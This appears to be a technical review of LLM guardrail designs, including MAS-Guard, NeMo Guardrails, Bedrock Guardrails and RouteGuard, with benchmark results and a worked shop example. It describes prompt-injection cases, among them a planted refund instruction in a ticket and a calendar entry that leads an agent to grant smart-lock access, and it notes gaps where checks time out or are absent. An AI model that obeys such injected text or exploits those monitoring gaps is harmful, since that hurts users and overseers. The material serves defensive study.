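In the shop, the customer's question goes to an expert that checks user input for attempts to manipulate the assistant. No expert runs when the assistant searches the company's files, if the shop has marked the search tool as read-only. The policy and the support ticket then go to a second expert, which checks tool results for injected instructions. If that expert misses the planted line and the assistant requests a refund, the third expert checks whether the refund serves the customer's request. None of the experts checks the final reply, so this layer would miss both the phone number and the two-day promise.

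Every expert returns "allow" or "block" with a short reason. The operator configures what happens after a "block". By default, a "block" from either injection expert stops the text, and one from the tool-call expert prompts the user to confirm the action. MAS-Guard can also send the agent feedback and let it try again, an option called reflection. When several checks respond to one event, MAS-Guard takes the strictest action, in the order block, confirm, reflect, allow.

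The software runs eligible experts in parallel, so the operator waits only for the slowest one. This makes little difference at present, because each of the three experts covers a different type of event. It would matter if the operator added, for example, a personal-data expert for tool results.

A second layer covers the whole application. For each agent, the developer writes a charter describing its role, what it may send and receive, and which capabilities it may use. Ordinary code checks message formats, capabilities and which agents may contact each other, while a language model checks whether the content fits the role. In one test, an attacker posing as an e-learning director turned a quiz for one student into a request for every student's records. The local experts let the request through, but the charter check blocked it.

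Kachuee and colleagues compared MAS-Guard with eight other defences, including LlamaFirewall. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra as the agent, these shares of attacks succeeded:

| Benchmark | Main threat | No guardrail | LlamaFirewall | MAS-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OverThink | Text that makes the model waste computation | 34.5% | 35.4% | 0.0% |
| Agent Security Bench | Injections and malicious tools | 44.6% | 19.6% | 13.2% |
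| ACIArena | Attacks that spread between agents | 24.0% | 22.7% | 11.0% |
| AgentLeak | Leaks of private data | 23.1% | 21.6% | 5.0% |
| TAMAS | Compromised or colluding agents | 7.6% | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| OmniLeak | Leaks from a database | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| All cases | | 27.1% | 22.1% | 4.8% |

MAS-Guard reduced the overall rate from 30.6% to 4.2% with Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B as the agent, and from 30.9% to 8.8% with Grok-4.3. Average scores on harmless tasks fell only slightly, by 1.6 points with GPT-5.6-Terra and by about half a point with each of the other models.

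OverThink accounts for about a third of the attack cases and more than half of MAS-Guard's overall reduction with GPT-5.6-Terra. On the other attacks, MAS-Guard lowers the success rate from 23.0% to 7.5%, and LlamaFirewall lowers it to 14.9%. Meta did not design LlamaFirewall to stop attacks that waste computation, so the OverThink result mostly shows that a set of specialists protects only against the risks that someone planned for. The Oracle team also ran LlamaFirewall's AlignmentCheck on a smaller model than Meta's best one and turned off part of CodeShield.

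The charters give MAS-Guard another advantage. The team had an OpenAI model draft them from each benchmark's documentation and from sample cases outside the test set. For AgentLeak, a program filled in the charters from each test case's own list of permitted and forbidden data. Without charters, the three experts still cut the overall rate from 27.1% to 7.8%, but they did almost nothing against attacks that spread between agents, where nearly all of the improvement came from the charters.

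These results support dividing checks by event and by role, but they don't show that three prompts work better than one. Testing that would require giving the same Gemma model a single prompt for all three jobs, and the paper's ablation (a test that switches parts off in turn) only removes whole layers. Using one model also gives up some of the expected benefits of specialists, since an outage disables all three experts and an upgrade means retesting every prompt. Developers can still test and revise each prompt separately and trace a verdict to one expert.

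### Protect AI's argument for many small models

*Specialized Models Beat Single LLMs for AI Security* (2025), from the security company Protect AI, makes a broader claim for separate models. Protect AI sold such models, so this is a vendor's position. Palo Alto Networks has since bought the company.

Protect AI trains separate detectors for inputs and outputs. It says it can adopt an established model for detecting personal data and spend its effort on newer threats such as prompt injection. Small models are quick to retrain, so the company can respond to a new attack much as an antivirus company does, and retraining one detector cannot make another worse. Each detector also has its own threshold, can run on an ordinary processor, and keeps working if another crashes.

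Protect AI offers little evidence that its models are more accurate. It reports an F1 of 0.97 for an encoder and 0.81 for a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but it names no test set and doesn't say whether it trained the language model for the task. It also claims that larger models handle varied threats better only above 70 billion parameters. WildGuard and YuFeng-XGuard are far smaller, but both outscored GLiNER Guard's encoders on content safety. Protect AI's remaining evidence is that users have downloaded its injection detector over 4.6 million times, which shows that the detector is popular but not that it is accurate.

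The practical arguments are better, though some don't require separate models. PGuard, for example, has 116 separate thresholds in a single guard. Separate detectors also don't cover for one another when one crashes. If the personal-data detector fails, phone numbers will get through even while the injection detector keeps working, unless the operator has set the system to block traffic when a detector is down. The strongest argument is that detectors can be retrained separately, because separate weights rule out the task interference that a shared model can cause.

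Protect AI also argues that Meta conceded the point by releasing PromptGuard separately from Llama Guard, its general content guard. But Meta uses both unified and separate models. It announced LlamaFirewall together with Llama Guard 4, which it calls a unified safeguard for text and images, and it uses another model to detect attacks.

### Choosing, connecting and maintaining the parts

An operator who prefers specialists still has to choose among them, and two detectors for the same risk can perform very differently. Meta compared several injection detectors on AgentDojo, setting each detector's threshold so that false alarms reduced the agent's utility by 3%. PromptGuard 2 prevented 81.2% of attacks, while Protect AI's detector prevented 22.2%. Meta was testing its own product against a competitor's, but even a much smaller gap would matter more to the operator than whether its guard was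 unified or modular.

Connecting the parts takes judgment too. In MAS-Guard, someone has to write the charters, mark the read-only tools and decide which events each expert covers. Kachuee and colleagues acknowledge that developers must maintain these policies themselves. A charter can be loose enough to let unsafe actions through or strict enough to block legitimate work. If a check takes too long, MAS-Guard cancels it and lets the event pass, so an operator also has to watch for timeouts.

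Single guards also need maintenance, but a modular system has more parts that can go out of date. Protect AI's open-source toolkit, LLM Guard, offered more than 35 scanners for risks such as personal data, leaked passwords and prompt injection. Ben at Grepture, in *LLM Guard Is Archived*, reports that its code repository became read-only on 9 July 2026. The software still runs, but users themselves now have to fix security flaws, retrain the detectors and add patterns for new kinds of access key. Grepture sells a replacement, so it has an interest in making the situation sound urgent.

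LlamaFirewall has also changed little since its launch. A year after version 1.0.3 came out on 29 May 2025, the Python package index piwheels still listed it as the latest release (*llamafirewall*). Researchers still use the system for comparison, as in MAS-Guard and *ToolSafe* (2026). The cloud company Groq has offered the PromptGuard 2 detector as a preview (Groq, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*). In August 2026, Meta's documentation page *Llama Prompt Guard 2* still listed the detector as the current version and as supporting the Llama 3 and Llama 4 models, although Meta had already released its newer Muse models. Meta advises operators to fine-tune the detector on data from their own application and warns that attackers may develop ways around it.

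## The case for one platform that hosts many detectors

An operator with several detectors has to decide which runs first, what happens when one crashes, and where to log the results. NVIDIA centralises these decisions. Its *Architecture Overview* describes a configuration that holds the policy, a runtime that carries it out, and outside systems, such as safety models, that do much of the checking. The application calls one interface and receives either an approved reply or a safe substitute.

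No detector can set the order of checks by itself. If two detectors rewrite the same message simultaneously, each works from the original text and the software can't combine their versions. NVIDIA's faster engine, IORails, therefore runs the checks one after another whenever one of them rewrites text. It puts the rewriting checks first, so later checks receive the masked version. Failures need a common rule too. MAS-Guard lets an event pass when a check times out, while IORails blocks on most errors inside a check.

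Red Hat makes a similar argument about tools. Its service lets operators define rails once and enforce them at a shared gateway on tool calls from different agents.

A platform doesn't make its detectors more accurate. If the shop uses a weak injection detector, the planted line will get through no matter how well the platform orders and logs the checks. The platform's advantages are consistent control and the ability to act at many checkpoints, including some where a detector alone would be little use.

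### One message through NeMo Guardrails

The shop could start with the configuration below. It also needs a list of models and a prompt for the input check, which the example leaves out.

```yaml
rails:
  input:
    flows:
      - self check input
  retrieval:
    flows:
      - mask sensitive data on retrieval
  output:
    flows:
      - mask sensitive data on output
  config:
    sensitive_data_detection:
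      retrieval:
        entities:
          - PHONE_NUMBER
      output:
        entities:
          - PHONE_NUMBER
```

Each entry under `flows` names a check from NVIDIA's catalogue. The first uses a language model to judge whether the customer's message is acceptable. The other two mask phone numbers with Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft.

A second file describes the conversation in Colang, NVIDIA's language for dialog rails:

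```
define user ask about return
  "Can I still send these headphones back?"
  "How long do I have to return something?"

define user request refund
  "I want my money back"
  "Please refund my order"

define user give order number
  "It's 48213"
  "My order number is 77190"

define bot suggest asking staff
  "I'm not sure about that. Please ask our staff."

define flow answer return question
  user ask about return
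  bot answer return question
  $support = execute check_facts
  if $support < 0.5
    bot remove last message
    bot suggest asking staff

define flow handle refund request
  user request refund
  bot ask order number
  user give order number
  $allowed = execute check_refund
  if $allowed
    execute issue_refund
    bot confirm refund
  else
    bot refuse refund
```

The quoted lines under `define user` are examples of what customers write, and the quoted line under `define bot` is a fixed reply. Each flow lists steps in order. `execute` runs a function, and the shop's developers would write `check_refund` and `issue_refund`.

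NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide* describes how the runtime handles a message as a series of events, each of which can trigger others. When the customer asks whether she can still return her headphones, the input rail lets the question through. The runtime then finds the five example messages closest to hers in meaning and puts them in a prompt. A language model uses this prompt to restate her question as "ask about return". NVIDIA calls such a phrase a canonical form.

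Next, the runtime looks for a flow that continues from "ask about return". The first flow matches, and its next step is to answer the question. If no flow had matched, the runtime would have given the language model the five most relevant flows and asked it to predict a step.

The runtime searches the shop's documents only after the choice of step, as in the guide's event log, although NVIDIA's overview lists retrieval before dialog. The retrieval rail masks the other customer's phone number in the support ticket, so the model never receives it. The planted instruction stays in because nothing in this configuration checks for injections. NVIDIA's catalogue has 11 retrieval checks. Eight find or mask personal data, and none is a dedicated injection detector, though the shop could probably load one through a general rail for classifiers from Hugging Face.

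The model now writes a reply based on the two documents. The planted line can distort this reply, but it can't start a refund if the shop issues refunds only as a step in the second flow. The runtime had already chosen the next step before the ticket arrived. An assistant that lets the model pick its own tools would lack this protection, so it would need a tool rail to check the refund request.

In the last two checks, the output rail masks any phone number in the draft and the flow runs its fact check. Neither document supports the promise of a refund within two days, so an accurate check gives the draft a low score and the customer receives the fixed reply. The flow removes the whole message, so she also loses the correct answer about the 45-day limit.

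If the fact check uses a language model, this exchange takes four model calls, one each for the input check, the canonical form, the reply and the fact check. An assistant without guardrails could answer with one call.

### Why a safety score cannot replace a dialog rail

Most of the guardrails described so far take a text and return a label or a score. A dialog rail takes the customer's message together with the state of the conversation and returns the next step:

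$$\text{classifier: } y_t = f(x_t) \qquad\qquad \text{dialog rail: } (a_t,\, q_{t+1}) = g(q_t,\, u_t)$$

Here *x* is the text at turn *t* and *y* is its label. For the dialog rail, *u* is the canonical form of the message, *q* is the conversation's current place in the flows, and *a* is the step to take.

Suppose a customer writes only "48213". If the assistant has just asked for an order number, it should check whether that order qualifies for a refund. If this is the customer's first message, it should ask what the number means. A classifier that scores only the message gives the same score in both cases. A guard such as UniGuard can take the whole conversation as input, but it would still return "safe" both times, so another component would have to choose the next step.

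A flow can use a classifier, however. The first flow in the example calls a fact check and branches on the score. One dialog rail can use many detectors this way, which illustrates the argument for a shared platform on a small scale.

The nearest alternative is to instruct the assistant in its prompt to ask for an order number and check it before any refund. Rebedea and colleagues call prompting the most common way to add such rules. But the model may not follow the instruction, and the planted line competes with it in the same prompt. With Colang, ordinary software carries out the steps in the order the developer wrote them.

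The software can follow the right flow only if the language model first picks a suitable canonical form. Older chatbots chose from a closed list of intents, which made them predictable but rigid. NeMo Guardrails uses the developer's list as guidance and lets the model write new forms, so it can handle unforeseen requests. But the model can also word a familiar request in a way that matches no flow. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) therefore argues that the toolkit's effectiveness depends closely on how well its nearest-neighbour search finds similar examples.

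### The 2023 tests

Rebedea and colleagues measured this weakness by turning a set of bank customers' messages with 77 intents into a Colang application and testing several models on 231 of the messages. The table gives the share of these messages for which the system chose the right next step, first when the canonical form had to match exactly and then when a similar phrase was enough.

| Model | Exact match | Similar phrase accepted |
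|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 83% | 84% |
| Falcon-7B | 75% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 45% | 73% |
| Dolly-v2-3B | 40% | 64% |

GPT-3.5-turbo did worse than the small open model Falcon-7B because it worded its canonical forms more freely. With only one stored example for each intent, text-davinci-003 dropped from 83% to 63%. Even the best result in the table means a wrong step for about one message in six, which would be a serious problem for a flow that pays out money.

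The safety rails helped weaker models most. On a test of 200 prompts, GPT-3.5-turbo blocked most of the harmful ones without rails, while text-davinci-003 blocked only 24% of them. With rails checking input and output, text-davinci-003 blocked 97%. The rails also blocked 5% of the helpful prompts.

The fact-checking rail was right 80% of the time on an equal mix of supported and unsupported answers. Another rail looked for invented facts by asking the model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agreed. The researchers tried it on 20 questions with false premises, such as when a non-existent undersea city was founded. With the rail, the number of questions GPT-3.5-turbo handled properly rose from 13 to 19.

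These results are weak evidence of the platform's accuracy today. The tests used models that are now old, and the safety rails were all prompts to general-purpose language models. Rebedea and colleagues wrote that they hoped to supplement the prompts with custom models. The library now has 36 built-in rails, many of which call dedicated models or outside services instead.

Replies from the 2023 version also took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as unguarded ones, because it made separate model calls for the canonical form, the next step and the reply. The researchers were looking into using a single call for all three. NVIDIA now has a `single_call` setting for dialog rails, but it is off in the sample configuration.

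### Two engines, each with gaps

NeMo Guardrails now has two engines. LLMRails runs Colang and handled the exchange above. IORails skips Colang and calls each check directly. According to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*, IORails is stateless, meaning that it keeps no record of the conversation between turns, and it can't run dialog rails, retrieval rails or a developer's custom actions. NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support* counts the built-in checks that each engine can run:

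| Checkpoint | In the catalogue | LLMRails | IORails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 34 | 34 | 33 |
| Retrieval | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Tool call | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Tool result | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Output | 36 | 36 | 29 |

IORails also lacks seven output checks, six of which need the retrieved passages. One of those six is NVIDIA's own fact check. An operator who switches to IORails for its speed therefore loses some protection against unsupported answers, as well as the checks on the documents.

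Some of this loss comes from the design that makes IORails fast. IORails can start generating a reply while the input checks are still running, and it discards the reply if a check blocks the message. That would be hard to combine with a dialog rail, because the reply depends on a step that the runtime hasn't chosen yet. A stateless engine could in principle run retrieval rails, since they need the retrieved passages but not the conversation history. IORails doesn't run them because NVIDIA hasn't given it a retrieval pipeline.

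By default, the software uses IORails only if that engine can run the whole configuration. Otherwise it switches to LLMRails and logs the reason. So if an operator adds a single retrieval check to a fast set of input and output checks, all the checks move to LLMRails. NVIDIA's comparison of the engines includes no timings, so it is unclear how much this slows the checks.

Tool checks create a harder conflict because NVIDIA's built-in checks on individual tools run only on IORails, with no fallback. The shop needs LLMRails to mask the ticket and run its flows, so if it adds NVIDIA's safety check for the refund tool to the same configuration, the software will not start.

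The shop can work around this by writing its own check into a Colang flow, as the example does with `check_refund`, or by running the tool checks in a separate copy of the software. A separate copy means two configurations and two runtimes, which a unified platform is meant to avoid. NeMo Guardrails can therefore cover all five checkpoints in one runtime only if developers write some of the tool checks themselves.

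IORails is growing quickly. NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails* lists four supported checks for an earlier version, and the engine now runs 62 of the 70 input and output checks. It may later support retrieval too. But NVIDIA says it deliberately limited per-tool checks to IORails, so that conflict may last.

### Amazon Bedrock Guardrails

Amazon offers a hosted version of the same idea, in which the customer chooses and configures safeguards and Amazon runs them. A single guardrail can combine all the safeguards in the table below. Amazon counts prompt-attack detection as one of its content filters, but the table lists it separately because it applies at a different point from the others.

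| Safeguard | What it checks for | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Content filters | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct | Prompts and responses |
| Prompt attacks | Jailbreaks, injections, attempts to extract the system's instructions | Prompts |
| Denied topics | Subjects that the operator rules out | Prompts and responses |
| Word filters | Exact words and phrases | Prompts and responses |
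| Sensitive information | Personal data and custom patterns | Prompts and responses |
| Contextual grounding | Answers that depart from the source or the question | Responses |
| Automated reasoning | Answers that break logical rules | Responses |

For the shop, the grounding check could catch the two-day promise, and a logical rule could catch an answer with the wrong return period. Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane*, documentation from a data company whose product connects to these safeguards, notes that automated reasoning reports problems but never blocks.

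According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the service runs all configured input checks in parallel. If any check flags the input, the service sends the user a preset message and discards the model's output. Otherwise, it checks the model's response and then passes it on, masks it or replaces it. AWS updates the models behind the safeguards automatically and advises customers to keep testing their guardrails.

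None of the safeguards can replace a dialog rail. A denied topic can stop the assistant from discussing investments, but it can't make the assistant ask for an order number before a refund. Amazon's service also doesn't check the model's written reasoning, and neither do the two NVIDIA engines.

Bedrock's guardrails cover retrieval only partially. A developer using Bedrock's workflow tool can attach a guardrail to a document search only if the same step also generates an answer, according to AWS's *Include guardrails in your flow in Amazon Bedrock*. In its security guidance for agents, AWS calls the retrieval of external content "the most commonly missed surface" for injections.

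The standard service also does not cover tool calls. It checks only what goes into the model and what comes out, so a tool can receive arguments that no guardrail has checked. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* gives developers sample code that calls a guardrail when a user message arrives, before each tool runs, and after the tool returns its result.

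However, the sample would not reliably protect the shop. Before a tool runs, the code sends each text argument to the guardrail separately, without the customer's question. The guardrail could find a phone number in a refund request, but it couldn't detect that the customer never asked for a refund. After a tool returns, the code labels the result as output, but Redpanda writes that prompt-attack detection applies only to input. If so, this check wouldn't look for the planted instruction in a ticket returned by a search tool. The normal check on the model's next prompt might still catch it, unless the shop has chosen to skip search results there.

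Amazon has since made its safeguards easier to use one at a time. In June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) announced InvokeGuardrailChecks, which developers can call at any step of an agent's work. AWS argues that each step carries different risks, so one guardrail for all of them is hard to scale. The new interface offers only the content filters, prompt-attack detection and the check for personal data. It returns scores between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses the threshold and the response, according to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*. This gives each team more freedom but spreads the policy across every application's code, which a central platform is supposed to prevent.

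A day later, AWS announced a way to bring the policy back to one place. Its *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes checks at a gateway between agents and the tools, models and other agents they call. The gateway enforces the policy outside the agent's code and logs each decision. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* explains that the policy compares each check's score with a threshold and allows or denies the request. The policy also controls which actions an agent may take. The shop could use it to deny the assistant access to the refund tool, so the planted instruction would fail even if every detector missed it.

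## Accuracy across risk categories

Access rules will not detect a threat or a customer who writes about self-harm, so an operator still needs accurate detectors. Whether a single guard can detect many risks accurately depends on whether the detection tasks interfere with or help one another.

Either can happen. During training, software computes a gradient *g* for each task, which shows how changes to the model's weights would affect the error on that task. If tasks A and B share weights, each training step moves the weights against the sum of both gradients. For a small step size η, the error on task A changes by roughly

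$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta \left( \lVert g_A \rVert^2 + g_A \cdot g_B \right)$$

The first term always lowers the error. The second lowers it further if both tasks pull the weights in the same direction, so examples of B help with A. If B pulls the weights in the opposite direction more strongly than A does, the error on A rises. For instance, content moderation data teaches a guard that text about deleting emails is harmless, while agent-safety data teaches it that the same text can describe a violation, such as an agent deleting a user's emails without permission. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025), which reviews the general problem before turning to alloys, lists three causes of interference: conflicting gradients, tasks that need different internal representations, and unequal amounts of data, which let the larger task dominate training.

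Few tests change only the number of risks a model trains on. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) points out that published comparisons of guard models usually change several factors at once, such as size, training data and output format. Two teams have come fairly close to varying only the number of risks, and they reached opposite conclusions.

### GuardZoo: one set of categories for nine datasets

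In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that a single guard suffers from task interference. To test this, they built GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 samples from nine existing datasets. The samples include single prompts, conversations and records of agents' actions. The datasets categorize harm differently, so the team merged their categories into 15, including self-harm, cyberattack, copyright violations and agent safety.

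The team then relabelled all the samples. Three commercial models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) each judged whether a sample was unsafe and which categories it violated. The team accepted a label only if all three agreed on both points, which they did for 20,133 samples. Human annotators decided the other 12,327. The paper calls the benchmark human-annotated, but people decided only 38% of the labels, and any mistake that all three models made would have stayed in the labels.

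About half of the samples are unsafe, and 35% of those fall into more than one category. In one case, a user asks an agent for the details of a doctor's appointment. The calendar entry contains a planted instruction to give someone permanent access to the user's smart lock, and the agent obeys. GuardZoo labels this as an agent-safety violation, a cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour.

The categories differ greatly in size. Among samples with only one label, 2,259 are hate speech or harassment and 70 are child abuse.

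### RouteGuard: a router and five experts

The team's own system, RouteGuard, divides the categories into five domains and gives each its own guard model, called an expert. A router, which is also a fine-tuned guard model, decides which experts see each text. If *V\** is the set of categories that a text *x* really violates and *D* with index *i* is the set of categories in domain *i*, the router learns to choose

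$$R^*(x) = \{\, i \mid V^* \cap D_i \neq \emptyset \,\}$$

For the calendar case, the right answer is the agent, cybersecurity and non-violent experts. For a safe text the right answer is the empty set, which the paper calls the null route, and no expert runs. Each expert learns to list the violated categories in its own domain and to answer "none" if there are none, even when the text is unsafe for some other reason. RouteGuard then combines the answers of all the experts that ran:

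$$V(x) = \bigcup_{i \in R(x)} E_i(x)$$

If the result is empty, the text counts as safe. Suppose the router sends the calendar case only to the agent expert, which answers correctly. RouteGuard still labels the text unsafe but reports only one of its three categories. A routing mistake can therefore lower the category scores without changing the safe-or-unsafe score.

Mo and colleagues trained experts and single models from Qwen3Guard at three sizes. The table gives macro F1 by domain for the smallest and largest sizes.

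| Domain | Categories listed | Expert, 0.6B | Single model, 0.6B | Expert, 8B | Single model, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 1 | 94.37 | 80.64 | 93.62 | 83.12 |
| Cybersecurity | 3 | 83.68 | 80.62 | 83.66 | 81.37 |
| Physical harm | 5 | 78.63 | 73.12 | 80.29 | 78.34 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 1 | 81.53 | 82.58 | 83.31 | 82.80 |
| Social risks | 4 | 70.66 | 68.94 | 71.82 | 74.23 |

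At 0.6 billion parameters, the experts score higher than the single model in four domains, while the single model scores about a point higher on non-violent misconduct. At 8 billion, the expert scores slightly higher on non-violent misconduct, but the single model scores higher on social risks, which include hate speech, sexual content and misinformation.

The agent-safety results are the paper's best evidence that learning to detect one kind of risk can interfere with learning another when both use the same weights. If this interference came only from small models' limited capacity, the experts' advantage should shrink as the models grow. It mostly does on physical harm, falling from 5.5 points to 2, but on agent safety it is still more than 10 points at the largest size. Agent-safety violations also look least like the rest of the benchmark, since they often consist of an ordinary action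 that nobody authorised.

The paper's description of the experts lists 14 categories, leaving out the terrorism and organised crime category. This may be a mistake. If no expert covers that category, RouteGuard can never assign it.

### Why large gains by domain become a small gain overall

The results for the whole system are much closer. The number in a RouteGuard model's name gives only the size of its router. Each of the five experts has 0.6 billion parameters, so the full system has 3 billion more parameters than the router alone. Every model in the table was fine-tuned on the same data.

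| System | Total parameters | Unsafe F1 | Macro F1 | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 0.6B | 89.81 | 62.65 | 69.83 |
| RouteGuard-0.6B | 3.6B | 88.67 | 67.76 | 70.58 |
| Single Qwen3Guard-4B | 4B | 91.38 | 69.93 | 71.27 |
| RouteGuard-4B | 7B | 91.45 | 70.24 | 71.88 |
| Single Qwen3Guard-8B | 8B | 91.26 | 70.54 | 71.84 |
| RouteGuard-8B | 11B | 91.48 | 70.99 | 72.21 |

Unsafe F1 measures only whether the system recognises unsafe text, while macro and micro F1 measure whether it names the right categories. Micro F1 pools all the category decisions, so common categories count for more. The team computed both category scores on unsafe samples alone, so false alarms on safe text don't affect them.

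RouteGuard-8B leads the best single model by 0.45 points of macro F1. However, each system in the table has a higher macro F1 than the next smaller one by total size, whether or not it has experts. Total size overstates RouteGuard's computation because it doesn't run all its experts on every text, but the table contains no evidence that dividing a model into experts works better than using a larger model.

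Much of the shrinkage arises because RouteGuard-8B, which uses the 0.6B experts, is compared with the 8B single model. In that pairing, the experts lead by 11 points on agent safety and 2 on cybersecurity, roughly tie on physical harm, and trail by about 1 point on non-violent misconduct and 3.6 on social risks. If each domain is weighted by its number of listed categories (one for agent safety, four for social risks), the experts' average lead is about 0.3 points, before accounting for any routing mistakes.

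Routing then takes its own share. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a router forwards 90% of the unsafe cases in a domain to the right expert, and that the expert catches 95% of the cases it receives. The system catches

$$0.90 \times 0.95 = 0.855$$

or 85.5% of them. A single guard that catches 88% would do better, although the expert is clearly the stronger judge. To match that guard, the router would have to forward nearly 93% of the cases.

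These percentages are invented, and Mo and colleagues don't publish the real ones. They tested the same five experts with several routers. A simple router that copies the labels of the most similar training examples gave a macro F1 of 48.55. Three other established routing methods gave 58 to 59, and the fine-tuned routers gave 67.76, 70.24 and 70.99 in order of size. Poor routing can therefore lower the score by far more than specialisation raises it. The paper has no result for a perfect router, so it is unclear how much RouteGuard-8B still loses to routing errors.

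The domain scores and the overall scores also can't come from the same calculation on the same cases. The 8B single model scores above 74 in every domain but only 70.54 overall, and an average can't be lower than all of its parts. Even a score of zero on terrorism would lower the average only to about 73. Perhaps the team scored each domain only on texts that belong to it, which would hide wrong labels on other texts. One therefore can't expect the small agent expert's 13.7-point lead to carry over to the overall score.

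Chance could also explain a lead of 0.45 points, since a 7-point change in one of the 15 categories is enough to produce it. Only about a dozen test samples are likely to have child abuse as their sole label, and the results tables include no margins of error.

### Unfamiliar sources and interchangeable experts

RouteGuard has a clearer advantage on text from sources it was not trained on. Mo and colleagues excluded ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, two of the nine datasets, from training and used the 6,663 samples in them as a separate test.

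| System | Unsafe F1 | Macro F1 | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Qwen3Guard-8B | 36.94 | 19.23 | 23.08 |
| Single Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.11 | 28.93 | 46.38 |
| RouteGuard-4B | 66.05 | 31.01 | 53.08 |
| RouteGuard-8B | 66.33 | 30.37 | 53.00 |

All the systems do far worse on unfamiliar sources than on familiar ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best single model on familiar sources, falls furthest, and RouteGuard beats it by a wide margin despite using the same family of models. But Llama Guard 3, also a single model, recognises unsafe text about as well as RouteGuard, though it trails by 6.6 points of micro F1 in naming the category. That gap would matter to an operator who sends self-harm cases to a counsellor and threats to a security team, but hardly to one who blocks everything unsafe.

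The team also tested whether dividing the experts by risk matters. They trained five 0.6-billion-parameter guards that each covered every category and differed only in their random starting point. This setup is a form of mixture of experts, in which a router chooses among models without assigned subjects. For each training text, the team tried every combination of a given number of experts and trained the router to pick the best combination.

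With a 0.6B router and two experts per text, this system slightly outperformed RouteGuard on macro F1. With a 4B router it barely improved, and RouteGuard scored higher. Specialisation therefore helps only if the router is good enough. RouteGuard-0.6B's 5-point lead over the single 0.6B model also seems less likely to come from reducing task interference, because a set of near-identical generalists achieves the same lead.

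Mo and colleagues claim one more advantage for RouteGuard, that developers can add a new domain without retraining the existing experts.

### Different names for the same harm

Guards that had no fine-tuning on GuardZoo have category scores so low that the models look useless.

| Guard | Unsafe F1, before tuning | Macro F1, before | Unsafe F1, after tuning | Macro F1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
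| Llama Guard 3 8B | 69.87 | 3.86 | 90.46 | 68.80 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 80.23 | 26.63 | 91.26 | 70.54 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 75.61 | 40.79 | 90.88 | 69.66 |

Llama Guard 3 recognises a good share of the unsafe text, but its macro F1 is below 4. The main reason is that each guard is trained on its developers' own taxonomy, or list of risk categories, which differs from GuardZoo's. If a guard correctly flags a text but names a category that doesn't correspond to one of GuardZoo's 15, it is marked as missing the expected label and possibly as giving a wrong one. Fine-tuning teaches the model GuardZoo's categories and raises macro F1 by 65 points. Unsafe F1 also rises by about 20 points, so the guard learns something about GuardZoo's boundary between safe and unsafe text too.

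These lists don't match one to one. *Lost in Localization* (2025) maps the categories of 11 guardrails onto those of its own safety benchmark, RabakBench. Amazon has separate categories for violence and misconduct, and OpenAI's moderation service has one called "illicit/violent" that falls under both. Microsoft has no category for insults and files them under hate. So if a customer insults the shop's courier, "hate" is a correct answer from Microsoft's service but a wrong one from Amazon's. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that taxonomies differ even between products and change with regulation, which is a problem for models with a fixed list.

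*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi et al., 2026) replaces the list of risk categories with questions. It trains a guard with 3 billion parameters that takes a text and a question such as "Does this content promote violence?" and answers yes or no. The same model can then train on datasets with incompatible categories, because each label becomes an answer to a question. The training data also pairs one text with two questions. For example, a description of a kidnapping gets "yes" for kidnapping and "no" for physical violence. This teaches the guard to apply the definition in the question rather than merely react to unpleasant text.

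Shieldstral averaged an F1 of 84.9 on text benchmarks, the same as OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard. On categories that the team designed separately from those in training, it scored 91.3, while OpenAI's model scored 94.1. Each question yields only one score, so an operator who wants separate answers for 15 categories has to ask 15 questions.

### Evidence that tasks can share a model

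Adding a task to Shieldstral's training interfered mildly with its general safety classification. After training on public datasets alone, the model had an F1 of 88.5 on Aegis 2.0, a general safety set, but only 61.1 on a test of fine distinctions between categories. Adding 4.4 million generated examples of such distinctions raised the score on that test to 84.4 and lowered the Aegis 2.0 score to 87.1.

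The team then recovered most of the loss by merging, or combining the weights of separately trained versions of a model. Their final mixture (60% of the version with both kinds of data, 30% of the version with public data, 10% of an ordinary instruction-following model) scored 88.0 and 88.7. Calvi and colleagues measured all these results on validation data that they also used to choose the mixture, so the final scores may be a little too high.

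The strongest claim for sharing comes from Dynamo AI, a company that sells guardrails. *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) compares TaskGuard, a small classifier trained for one policy at a time, with a multi-task version, MultiTaskGuard. The comparison uses seven public datasets for prompt injection, toxic language and content safety.

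| Test (F1) | TaskGuard | MultiTaskGuard |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSet, prompt injection | 80.11 | 91.67 |
| SafeGuard, prompt injection | 92.73 | 96.50 |
| ToxicChat, toxic language | 81.39 | 97.24 |
| SetFit, toxic language | 90.04 | 98.09 |
| Aegis 1.0, content safety | 81.65 | 86.46 |
| OpenAI Moderation, content safety | 70.22 | 87.15 |
| BeaverTails, content safety | 77.78 | 76.23 |
| Average | 81.99 | 90.48 |

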